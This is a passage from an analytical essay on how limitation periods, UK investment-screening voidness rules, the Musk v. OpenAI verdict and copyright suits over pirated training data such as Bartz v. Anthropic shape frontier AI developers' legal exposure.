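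Warning investors about a risk does not protect a company that knows the risk has already materialized. In March 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, and shareholders sued within days. The Ninth Circuit let the case go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. A frontier developer could face a similar suit if it warned that its models might leak data when it knew one already had.

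After Transocean's Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, investors sued, alleging that a 2007 merger document had misdescribed the company's safety practices. The fund that sued first had no right to bring the claim, and by the time another fund stepped in that December, three years had passed since the document. In 2016 the Second Circuit held that the five-year cut-off in the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not cover suits over documents that ask shareholders for their votes, which still expire after three years, as Mondaq's *Second Circuit Holds Sarbanes-Oxley’s Five-Year Statute of Repose Applies to Claims* explains.

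The maker of the dosing model could escape in the same way. Suppose its annual report for March 2027 falsely said that it had tested the model on patients with kidney disease. Investors who bought shares because of that report would have until March 2032 to sue, two years before the audit found the errors. In 2034, only the SEC could still act, by suing to recover profits from a knowing fraud. If the company had repeated the claim every year, each report would have been a new violation with its own five-year period, and more recent investors could have sued, but the patient would receive none of the money that they or the SEC recovered.

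A developer can avoid those later claims by no longer discussing safety. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main securities fraud rule over an omission unless it makes something else the company said misleading. Longer periods therefore encourage developers to check their safety statements, but also to make fewer of them. Fewer statements would leave regulators and outside researchers, who rely on what developers publish about their tests, with less information.

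## The UK rule that unapproved takeovers of AI companies are void

The UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets the government examine investments that might threaten national security. Since the act took effect on 4 January 2022, buyers of companies in certain sectors have needed approval before they complete the deal. Section 13 makes a deal completed without approval void, even if everyone involved is happy with it, and no court has to rule first. Under American securities law, by contrast, an improper contract usually stands until the innocent party cancels it.

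### Which deals need approval

A buyer must notify the government when its shares or votes in a company rise above 25%, rise above 50%, or reach 75%, according to Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act reforms*. The duty applies only if the company does certain kinds of work in the UK in one of 17 sensitive areas, which include defense, energy and AI. Shoosmiths, a British law firm, notes that the rule has no minimum turnover or market share, so it can cover a ten-person startup. Both British and foreign buyers need approval.

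The current AI definition covers companies that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cybersecurity. A frontier developer whose general-purpose models find software flaws could fall under the cybersecurity category, even if it is an American company that does the work in a London office.

Lewis Silkin's *National Security And Investment Act 2021* explains that the duty to get approval covers purchases of companies but not of assets. A purchase of only a model's weights therefore needs no approval and is not void without it, although the government can still examine and block it. RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* reports that the only deal the government blocked in the year to March 2026 was a Chinese-backed purchase of assets from Versarien, a graphene company. If a buyer avoided buying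 shares by copying Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection, the voidness rule would probably not apply either.

Once officials accept a notification as complete, they have 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a detailed review. A review ends in clearance or in a final order, which blocks the deal or attaches conditions. A buyer that completes a deal without approval commits an offense. The maximum penalties are a fine of £10 million or 5% of the buyer's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a prison term of five years, according to Shoosmiths' *National Security & Investment Act (updated)*.

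### A takeover that nobody notified

In the earlier example, the developer of the dosing model bought a smaller laboratory in 2026 and used its code to build the model. Suppose the laboratory was in Cambridge and made AI that detects cyberattacks. The developer paid the founders £40 million for all their shares, borrowing £25 million of it from a bank with the laboratory's shares as security. The developer's lawyers thought the laboratory only used AI made by others, so nobody notified the government.

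On the wording of section 13, the founders still own the shares. The developer has paid £40 million without acquiring them and would have to ask the founders, who may have spent the money, to return it. The bank can still demand repayment of the loan, but its security is worthless because the developer had no shares to pledge.

The section does not cover votes or later contracts, so general company and contract law applies to them. After the takeover, the developer voted its new shares to replace the laboratory's directors. If it never held the shares, that vote was invalid and the new directors were not properly appointed. The laboratory is still the same company, so its contracts with staff and customers would mostly continue. British company law also gives some protection to outsiders who deal in good faith with a company whose directors were not properly appointed.

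The developer is in a weaker position than an outsider would be, because its own directors transferred the laboratory's code to it. If the dosing model were earning billions by 2036, the founders would have a strong reason to point out the missed notification and ask for their company back. If the code had proved worthless, the developer might raise the missed notification itself, hoping to recover the £40 million.

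Retrospective validation can prevent this. Section 16, *Application for retrospective validation of notifiable acquisition*, lets anyone "materially affected" by the voidness apply, so the bank or the founders could do so without the developer's help. The applicant fills in a government form about the deal and the parties. In the year to March 2026, officials took an average of ten working days to accept such applications, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Officials then have the usual 30 working days to validate the deal or call it in.

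If the government validates the deal, the law treats it as approved from the start, so the vote and the bank's security also become valid. If the government imposes conditions, only the part of the deal that satisfies them becomes valid. For example, if the government let the developer keep no more than 49% of the laboratory, the founders would still own the other 51%. If the government blocks the deal, all of it stays void. Even when nobody applies, the government must deal with a void takeover within six months of learning of it, under *National Security and Investment Act 2021, Section 15*.

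### How far back the government can look

The government can also call in deals that did not need approval, such as asset sales, for up to five years after completion, but it must act within six months of learning of them. The five-year limit does not apply to deals that the buyer should have notified. The Cambridge takeover would still be void in 2046, and the government could still call it in.

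The act also covers deals completed on or after 12 November 2020, as TLT's *One year in* notes. That was the day after the government introduced the bill in Parliament, and almost 14 months before the act took effect. Deals completed before it took effect can't be void for lack of approval, because the duty to notify did not yet exist, but the government can call them in. The five years for doing so run from January 2022, so this power expires in January 2027. It doesn't cover Google's 2014 purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind.

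If the law had not reached back to cover earlier deals, buyers who feared it could have rushed to complete theirs while Parliament debated the bill. A buyer who completed a deal in 2021 could read the bill beforehand, unlike the companies that paid for old waste under Superfund. Because the government announced this retroactive liability at the start of the period it covers, it could have influenced buyers' conduct.

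### What the annual reports show

The government has to report on the system every year. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* and A&O Shearman's *Business as usual* give the main totals.

| Year to March | Notifications | Final orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,324 | 9 |
| 2025 | 1,143 | 17 |
| 2024 | 906 | 5 |
| 2023 | 865 | 15 |

Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) reports 1,324 notifications in the latest year, of which 1,135 were mandatory, 147 were voluntary and 42 were applications for retrospective validation. There were 55 validation applications the year before. Officials also identified 42 possible offenses of completing a deal without approval, down from 60. They imposed no penalties, but asked the companies for assurances that it would not happen again. As of July 2026 the government had never fined anyone for failing to notify, according to White & Case's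 *UK FDI* (2026). Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *It's that time of the year again*, wonder when the government will penalize someone to deter others.

A&O Shearman's *Business as usual* reports that AI fell from fourth to sixth place among the sectors with the most notifications, and describes this as interesting given the rapid dealmaking in the industry. The ranking is relative, so the number of AI notifications may still have risen.

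### Caution or paperwork

Buyers and their lawyers take the rule seriously. Lewis Silkin advises buyers to structure deals so that they can't be completed before clearance. Katten (2026) suggests that buyers in sensitive sectors allow for possible government conditions when they agree a price. The threat of a fine or prison may contribute, but voidness probably has more effect because it also worries people who would never be fined. A bank does not want to lend against shares that the borrower may not own, and anyone who later buys the company will want proof that the seller owns it. A judgment-proof buyer may not fear a £10 million fine, but it would still lose the company if the deal were void.

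The 147 voluntary notifications are the best evidence that the look-back period affects behavior. White & Case explains that some buyers notify the government of deals that don't need approval because it could otherwise call those deals in for review for five years. These buyers act before closing to prevent something that might happen years later, which companies facing distant damages claims often fail to do. But they can remove the risk by filing a form and waiting about eight weeks, whereas a chemical company in 1971 could not have obtained certainty about its buried drums.

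It is harder to tell whether the rule prevents dangerous deals. Of the notifications they reviewed, officials cleared 95.6% without a detailed review. That could mean the system mostly produces paperwork, or that buyers with dangerous plans dropped them without notifying anyone. The figures leave out abandoned plans, except for four that buyers withdrew after the government called them in.

The government expected many notifications, originally estimating 1,000 to 1,800 a year. It also expected to call in 70 to 95 deals a year, but called in only 60 in the latest year. Most notifications concern deals that pose little risk. Mitchell and colleagues report that buyers linked to China accounted for 2% of accepted notifications but 30% of call-ins and three of the nine final orders. British buyers accounted for 72% of accepted notifications. The total was almost four times the number under Germany's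 equivalent rules.

The late applications suggest that missed notifications are not all harmless. Two of the nine final orders came from applications for retrospective validation, or about one for every 20 such applications, compared with fewer than one for every 200 deals notified in advance. The numbers are too small to prove much, and officials may look harder at a buyer that has already broken the rules. Clifford Chance attributes the fall in late applications to growing familiarity with the duty to notify, which implies that many of the earlier buyers did not know about it and so could not have been deterred by the threat of voidness.

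### A narrower AI definition

The government has been trying to reduce unnecessary notifications, including for AI. In July 2025 it proposed that buying companies that use "off-the-shelf" AI for internal work should no longer require approval. It also proposed covering companies that create or improve AI capabilities, which would describe frontier developers more directly than the current list of uses. Some of the 25 responses on AI argued that the draft would still cover routine business activity. Some suggested a threshold based on computing power, and others wanted to limit the rules on testing to sensitive work such as safety tests of frontier models.

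In March 2026 the government said the definition would cover only companies that create or modify AI systems, and exclude most companies that only use them. Its response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), also promised to exclude licensed AI made by others and some routine modifications. Under that definition, a takeover of the Cambridge laboratory would still need approval, but a takeover of a law firm that subscribes to a chatbot would not.

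The changes may not reduce paperwork much. The government estimated that its proposals for all the sectors could lead to anywhere from 35 more notifications a year to 10 fewer, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). The changes also need secondary legislation, which RUSI described in late September as still to come. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) advises companies to keep using the existing definitions until that legislation takes effect. The government also plans to exempt some internal reorganizations, in which a group moves a company from one subsidiary to another. At present such a move can be void without approval, even though the same people control the company before and after.

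### Lenders, employees and the cost of forgiveness

The main objection to automatic voidness is that it harms people who did nothing wrong. The bank in the example could not have notified the government itself before the deal, since that duty falls on the buyer. Employees who swapped their shares in the laboratory for shares in the developer might not know which company they had a stake in. American securities law protects lenders who did not know of the violation, but section 13 has no such exception.

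Supporters can reply that validation solves most of these problems, since any affected person can apply and a successful application makes the deal valid from the start. The latest figures mostly support them, because only two final orders arose from late applications. But validation helps only people who know there is a problem, and employees are unlikely to know which approvals their employer obtained. It also doesn't help a bank, even an innocent one, if the government blocks the deal.

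Easy validation also weakens the deterrent. If the government approves almost every late application and fines nobody, a buyer with a harmless deal loses little by forgetting to notify. A buyer with a dangerous deal, however, has reason to expect a refusal and can't wait for the risk to expire. Voidness with validation therefore puts the most pressure on the deals the government would want to stop, unlike a flat fine for late paperwork. Innocent parties to those deals still bear losses. An exception for lenders who had checked whether the deal needed approval would reduce those losses without helping the buyer.

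### Why the rule does not transfer to a released model

Voidness works for a takeover because a takeover has a completion date, a known buyer and seller, and a transfer that the parties can often reverse. Lawyers can check before completion whether the government has approved it. The government can still make a useful decision years later, because the question is who should control the company from then on.

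If a law instead made the unapproved release of an AI model void, the most obvious thing to cancel would be the contract under which the clinic used the dosing model. The clinic would lose its right to use the software and any promises the developer had made about its accuracy. This would not help the patient, who had no contract with the developer. It would not undo the kidney damage either, or delete copies of the model if the developer had published its weights. Developers also release new versions often, and a court would have to decide which of them lacked approval. Validating the release after the injury would mainly protect the developer.

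A regulator could control releases by requiring approval and ordering developers to withdraw unapproved models, which is possible while a model runs on the developer's own servers. A rule that makes transactions void is better suited to agreements about a model, such as a sale of its weights. It also suits clauses that make a developer's customers pay for harm the model causes, which some American bills would void.

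## Musk v. OpenAI: a challenge to a restructuring dismissed as late

The UK rule makes an unapproved takeover void even if nobody complains. No such rule applied when OpenAI grew from a nonprofit laboratory into a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so anyone who wanted to undo the change had to sue in time. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was one of its largest early donors, sued in August 2024. In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long and the judge dismissed his claims, so no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

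### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015. They agreed that OpenAI's technology should benefit the public, that OpenAI would try to make it open source, and that nobody would run the organization for private gain. Musk gave about $38 million, according to FindLaw's copy of the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers issued in January 2026. This included $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020.

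By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the research. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, while the other three leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. That September Musk told them by email to stay a nonprofit or go off on their own, and said he would stop funding them until they committed. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman sent a similar assurance, but in November he wrote in his private notes that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie".

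Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 but kept paying its rent. Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary that August and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk did not reply to either. When OpenAI announced the subsidiary, he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it.

OpenAI then moved all its employees and almost all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. It described investors' returns as capped, but the cap was more than $250 billion, and the nonprofit would receive only the profits above it. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk the size of the cap or the extent of the transfer.

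Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. In October 2025, while Musk's suit was pending, OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept about 26% and Microsoft received 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

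Musk asked the court to order OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit company, as WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the for-profit subsidiary to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. OpenAI replied that Musk had donated without conditions, and that the restructuring had left the nonprofit with about $200 billion, making it one of the richest charities in the world.

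### Three cut-off dates

Under California law, a donation to a charity can create a charitable trust if it is made for a specific purpose, but not if it goes to the charity's general funds. The judge gave the jury the example of a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease. Musk said he had given his money for safe, open-source AI developed by a nonprofit, and that using it to build a closed, profitable company breached the trust. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

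Each claim had its own limitation period, subject to a discovery rule. Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) sets out the dates the jury had to apply.

| Claim | Period | Musk sued | Too late if he had notice before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust (OpenAI, Altman, Brockman) | 3 years | August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment (OpenAI, Altman, Brockman) | 2 years | August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2022 |
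| Aiding the breach (Microsoft) | 3 years | November 14, 2024 | November 14, 2021 |

The defendants pointed to what Musk had seen before those dates. He had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that the others were swindling him. He had received the draft terms in 2018 and the draft announcement in 2019. In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". A three-year period starting with that comment would have ended in September 2023, more than a year before he sued Microsoft.

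Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little. For example, Altman said in a March 2019 message that investors had been told never to expect a profit, which gave little indication of a cap above $250 billion. Musk said the 2019 and 2021 deals had not concerned him, and that he recognized the breach only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

Before trial, OpenAI asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to end the case as filed too late, and she refused. An American judge can decide a claim without a trial only if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. In her January order, which dealt with timing for the unjust enrichment claim and a fraud claim that the jury did not decide, she found that the evidence supported competing accounts of when Musk discovered the alleged wrong. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI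 abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), she had earlier refused for the same reason to dismiss the suit as late. These rulings meant only that a jury could reasonably have accepted Musk's account of the timing.

The trial took three weeks. Musk described three phases in which he gradually realized that OpenAI was becoming a commercial business, the last starting around 2022. The Ringer (2026) wrote that the account came across as convenient and did not hold the jury's attention. Both sides had agreed to a verdict form that put the questions about time limits first. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they answered none of the questions about what OpenAI had done. They did not have to identify the event that had put him on notice.

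The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, saying that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk announced on May 19 that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, calling the verdict a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date on which Musk had notice is a question of fact (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn factual findings.

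OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, insisted that the decision was substantive because it meant that Musk, who had founded the rival developer xAI in 2023, had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. The jury did make a substantive finding that Musk knew or should have known enough to sue years earlier. It did not find that he had delayed on purpose, and it did not decide whether his gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI breached one.

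### The attorney general's ten years

Musk's late filing does not bar a suit by the state. Public.Law's *Government Code section 12596* gives California's attorney general ten years from when a claim accrues to enforce a charitable trust or recover its property. The same limit applies to suits against anyone who helped break the state's charity laws, which could include an investor such as Microsoft. The attorney general could sue until March 2029 if a claim accrued when OpenAI announced its subsidiary in March 2019, or until January 2033 if it accrued with Microsoft's January 2023 investment.

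Those dates could move later if a court applied a discovery rule. The section sets no long-stop.

Federal securities law is less generous to the government, since the SEC gets no discovery rule when it seeks penalties. There are good reasons to treat charities differently, because investors who lose money have a motive to sue, but a charity exists for the public, and few members of the public could sue or would gain from winning. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then let people with a special interest in a trust sue as well, partly because leaving all enforcement to one office was impractical.

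Over OpenAI's objection, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor like Musk had such an interest. Other courts are free to disagree with her. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, written by two law academics, takes the case as evidence that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules on nonprofits. A donor may lose interest or, like Musk, become a competitor. Donors also can't obtain every remedy alone. Under *Government Code section 12591* (Public.Law), a court can't modify or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case.

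A ten-year period is useful only if the attorney general is willing to act. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's suit. He obtained safety conditions from OpenAI as part of approving the October 2025 restructuring, The Next Web reports. A regulator who negotiates before a change can shape it while it is still easy to alter, which a court could not have done for Musk in 2026. But having approved the restructuring, Bonta would find it awkward to argue later that it was unlawful. His successors might find it easier, and ten years covers at least two elections for the office. They could also act if OpenAI broke the conditions.

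### Does a short period reward a quiet change?

Musk said he would appeal because the ruling created "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. On this view, the ruling lets a company abandon its public mission, avoid attention for three years and then keep the proceeds.

That would be a strong objection to a long-stop but a weaker one to periods with a discovery rule. If OpenAI had created the subsidiary in secret, Musk could still have sued in 2024. He lost largely because OpenAI had told him about the subsidiary and he had publicly complained about Microsoft.

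A company can still benefit from telling donors a little at a time. Suppose a nonprofit developer announces a small commercial arm in 2027 and gradually moves its staff and models into it until 2031. A donor who sues in 2028 may be told that the arm is tiny and has harmed nobody, while one who sues in 2032 may be told that the limitation period ended in 2030. A court could avoid this by treating each transfer as a new breach with its own period, much as each false annual report starts a new period in securities law. Molo asked for something similar when he told the jury that the 2023 deal was "a horse of a different color". The jurors gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether they rejected that argument or thought Musk had known enough before 2021 to foresee where OpenAI was heading.

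The argument for a short limitation period is that it makes people who have notice of a change sue while a court can still undo it. The dates in this case give that argument some support. If Musk had notice in March 2019, he had until March 2022 to claim breach of trust, eight months before ChatGPT and ten months before Microsoft's $10 billion investment. A court could then have moved the staff and intellectual property back to the nonprofit and repaid a few billion dollars to investors. By the time of the trial, Microsoft had committed more than $100 billion, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and Brockman's stake alone was worth about $30 billion. Unwinding the restructuring would have hurt many employees and investors who had made no promises to Musk, so a judge might well have refused to do it even if Musk had proved his case.

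But if Musk first had notice in September 2020, when he complained about Microsoft, his three years to sue would have ended eight months after the 2023 deal. So a short limitation period can't guarantee that a donor sues before the decisive step. It also pushes donors to sue over a modest change because it might lead to a bigger one, when they have the least evidence and may still hope to settle privately.

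Under the present test, a company has reason to disclose enough to start the limitation period, but not necessarily enough to prompt a lawsuit. Much of the problem would disappear if the period started only when a nonprofit had disclosed the terms that matter, which for OpenAI would have included the cap on investors' profits and the share of its assets that it was moving. A developer that wanted certainty could then publish those terms, and a donor who read them and did nothing for three years would have little to complain about.

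### What the people involved expected

The evidence also gives a rare view of how people at a frontier developer and its main investor saw the risk of a dispute while they were making their decisions. In November 2017, Brockman wrote that he couldn't see them becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". In March 2018, after Altman shared his commercial plans with Microsoft, its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. In October 2020, shortly after Musk's public complaint, Microsoft executives discussed not wanting to get caught up in something, and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company needed to think through Musk's view of a closed OpenAI. Microsoft invested another $2 billion five months later.

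The people making the decisions knew a dispute was possible and went ahead. Microsoft protected itself by having OpenAI state in each investment agreement that the deal would not breach OpenAI's obligations to anyone else. These documents don't show that a lawsuit was a negligible worry. Brockman expected a fight with Musk, but that doesn't mean he expected a $150 billion claim, and nothing in the documents suggests that anyone was counting on a limitation period. Fear of Musk might also have led OpenAI to send him drafts in advance or to keep the nonprofit in charge for longer than it otherwise would have.

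One verdict can't show whether a longer limitation period for private suits would have made OpenAI act differently in 2019. The founders could not have known then that Musk would wait, and the potential rewards were so large that a few extra years of exposure may have mattered little. The verdict is more likely to affect how other developers deal with their donors, because their lawyers now have a good reason to send notices early and keep proof that donors received them.

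The jury's finding also depended on Musk being unusually well informed. He had sat on the board, received drafts by email and employed an OpenAI director. A discovery rule gave him no extra time, but it would give some to the patient injured by the dosing model in 2031, who received no drafts and made no public complaint.

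## Copyright claims over training data gathered years earlier

Musk lost his suit largely because he had watched OpenAI change for years. Authors whose books end up in a developer's training data usually can't see the copying, since it happens on the company's own computers. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books in 2021 and 2022. Three authors sued in 2024, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The case is the most fully documented example so far of a frontier developer having to pay for a latent liability, because the authors' lawyers obtained internal messages and Judge William Alsup quoted them at length.

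### Three years, but from when?

Under US law, a copyright owner has to sue "within three years after the claim accrued". The statute has no long-stop deadline and doesn't say whether a claim accrues when someone copies the work or when the owner finds out. Many federal appeals courts apply a discovery rule (Cleary Gottlieb, *Supreme Court Allows Copyright Damages Dating Back More Than Three Years*, 2024).

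Those courts used to disagree about how much an owner who sued late could recover. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, accepted such suits but allowed damages only for the three years before filing, so an owner who discovered a ten-year-old infringement could sue and recover nothing. The Supreme Court rejected that limit in *Warner Chappell Music, Inc. v. Nealy* (2024), holding that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages however old the infringement is. Sherman Nealy and a partner had recorded music in the 1980s, and the partner later licensed it to companies including Warner Chappell while Nealy was in prison, according to Faegre Drinker (2024). The infringements Nealy alleged began ten years before he sued (Stanford's *Warner Chappell Music, Inc. v. Nealy* (2024)).

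Suppose a developer copies a newspaper's archive in 2027, and the newspaper learns of it in 2035 from evidence in someone else's lawsuit. Under a discovery rule with a three-year limitation period, the newspaper has until 2038 to sue over the 2027 copying. If the period ran from the copying, the claim would have expired in 2030.

The Supreme Court only assumed that the discovery rule was correct. As Mintz's *Three Is (Not) A Magic Number* (2024) notes, Justice Gorsuch pointed out in dissent that this left open whether the Copyright Act allows the rule. In June 2025 the court declined to hear a case that raised the question. If it rejects the rule, many claims over old training data could end at once, much as its 1991 ruling on securities fraud ended investors' pending suits.

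### What Anthropic downloaded

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) gives the dates and sizes of three downloads. The last column shows when the authors' time to sue would have run out if the three-year limitation period had started with the copying.

| Pirate library | Downloaded | Copies | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | January or February 2021 | 196,640 | Early 2024 |
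| Library Genesis (LibGen) | June 2021 | At least 5 million | June 2024 |
| Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) | July 2022 | At least 2 million | July 2025 |

The plaintiffs sued on August 19, 2024. Without a discovery rule, they would have been about two months too late to sue over the LibGen download, the largest. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applies that rule, so the limitation period starts when plaintiffs discover the infringement or reasonably should have. The plaintiffs could hardly have known in June 2021 what a startup founded that January was downloading.

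Alsup wrote that Anthropic had many places to buy books but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". Ben Mann, another co-founder, downloaded the first two collections knowing that they were pirated. The company planned to keep every book forever, including those it had decided not to use for training.

Alsup found that Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little legal trouble as possible. That spring Turvey emailed major publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of print books, many of them used, from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and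 threw the paper away.

Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on books, and its models also suffered a "performance hit" when it stopped training on pirated copies, according to the court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025). The company looked for books to buy that would make up for the loss, but it did not delete the pirated copies.

### One company, two answers

Fair use is an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending on the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. On June 23, 2025, Judge Alsup ruled that training language models on the authors' books was fair use. He reasoned that the models turned the books into something very different, and that the authors had not alleged that Claude, Anthropic's AI service, gave users copies of them. He ruled that scanning the print books was also fair use, because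 each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and destroyed.

Alsup ruled that the same exception did not cover the pirated library. Anthropic had argued that it should, because the downloads were a step towards training. Alsup answered that building a permanent library was a separate use, that not every book in it went into training, and that each pirated copy replaced a sale. He doubted that piracy could be excused even if a company used the files immediately and then discarded them, but his ruling did not depend on that point.

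Alsup wrote that buying a book Anthropic had already pirated would not remove its liability, though a jury might consider the purchase when setting damages. By 2024 the company could therefore stop adding to its liability and perhaps reduce it a little, but it remained liable for what it had done in 2021 and 2022.

### How 482,460 books came to cost $1.5 billion

Copyright law makes old copying unusually expensive. An owner who registered a book in time can recover damages without proving any loss, because a jury can award a sum for each work within a range set by law. The court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) puts that range at $200 to $150,000, depending mainly on whether the company copied willfully or reasonably believed that the copying was fair. In July 2025, Judge Alsup let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with a registered book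 in the LibGen or PiLiMi downloads. Anthropic objected that $150,000 for each of five million books, or $750 billion, would be ruinous. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* calls this "bet-the-company" litigation, in which a defendant settles because losing could cost more than the company is worth.

Anthropic and the plaintiffs agreed on settlement terms on August 25, 2025. The final list had 482,460 works, about 7% of the copies downloaded. Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* reported that many files were duplicates or not books, and that many books had no copyright registration. At trial, the listed works could have brought up to $72 billion, or nothing if Anthropic had won. The settlement pays about $3,000 per work before lawyers' fees and costs, four times the $750 that courts most often award.

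Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement in July 2026. By then, owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works, according to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Several objectors have appealed (Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026)). Anthropic must keep paying into the fund during the appeals, but authors have to wait until they end to be paid.

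The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) also requires Anthropic to destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. Anthropic can keep its scans of purchased books. Some authors asked for more, including the deletion of AI models, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic stated in the agreement that neither collection had been in the training data of any model it had released commercially, but this statement does not cover Books3.

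In return, the owners of listed books gave up their claims over past copying and training, including claims they didn't know they had. A long-stop would have given Anthropic the same finality without payment. The release covers only conduct up to August 25, 2025, and does not license future training. Owners can still sue if a model reproduces their books.

The settlement also leaves other people free to sue over the same downloads, including the owners of unlisted works and those who opted out, who made 350 valid requests covering 1,802 works. Alsup had refused to let the plaintiffs represent owners of books in Books3, so anyone whose book appeared only there still has a claim. A class action normally pauses the limitation period for the people it seeks to represent until a judge excludes them. If such an owner first had reason to know of the copying when the suit began in August 2024, the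 three years would therefore run from Alsup's refusal in July 2025 until July 2028. The class action over Lehman Brothers did not extend the pension fund CalPERS's time to sue, because a long-stop applied, and a class action does not pause a long-stop.

A plaintiff can also learn of a claim from someone else's lawsuit. In January 2026 a group of music publishers, including Universal and Concord, sued Anthropic for allegedly downloading songbooks and lyrics from pirate libraries. They said they had learned of the downloads from the authors' case, and put the possible damages above $3 billion. They sued four and a half years after the LibGen download.

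### The New York Times and its own article

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train their models. OpenAI asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claims over copying done more than three years before the suit, which covered much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI said the newspaper should have known about the copying by the end of 2020, because it was common knowledge that the company trained on text from the web. Its evidence included an article about GPT-3 that the Times had published that November.

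On April 4, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the New York Times's copyright claims against OpenAI as untimely. A limitation period is a defense, so OpenAI had to show that the Times had discovered the infringement, or should have, early enough for the period to have expired. Stein found that it had not shown this. Knowing that a company trained a model on a vast amount of internet text is different from knowing that it copied a particular publisher's articles. It also did not matter much that the Times is a large company with its own lawyers, because the Second Circuit had ruled in 2024 that an owner's experience in enforcing copyrights does not by itself make the limitation period start sooner.

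Stein's ruling did not finally settle the question, because OpenAI can raise the defense again once the evidence is in. The ruling contrasts with Musk's case, which also depended partly on what he knew about OpenAI in the autumn of 2020. Musk had complained publicly that Microsoft had captured the company, which was close to the wrong he later sued over, whereas the Times had described a technology without identifying whose work had gone into it.

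A developer that describes its training data only in general terms therefore stays exposed to claims for longer than one that publishes a list of sources. It may still prefer to say little, because copyright owners can also use a list to identify whom to sue. OpenAI named the main datasets behind GPT-3 in 2020 but declined to describe those behind GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Legal risk would have been another reason, but OpenAI did not mention it.

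### Why Anthropic changed its methods

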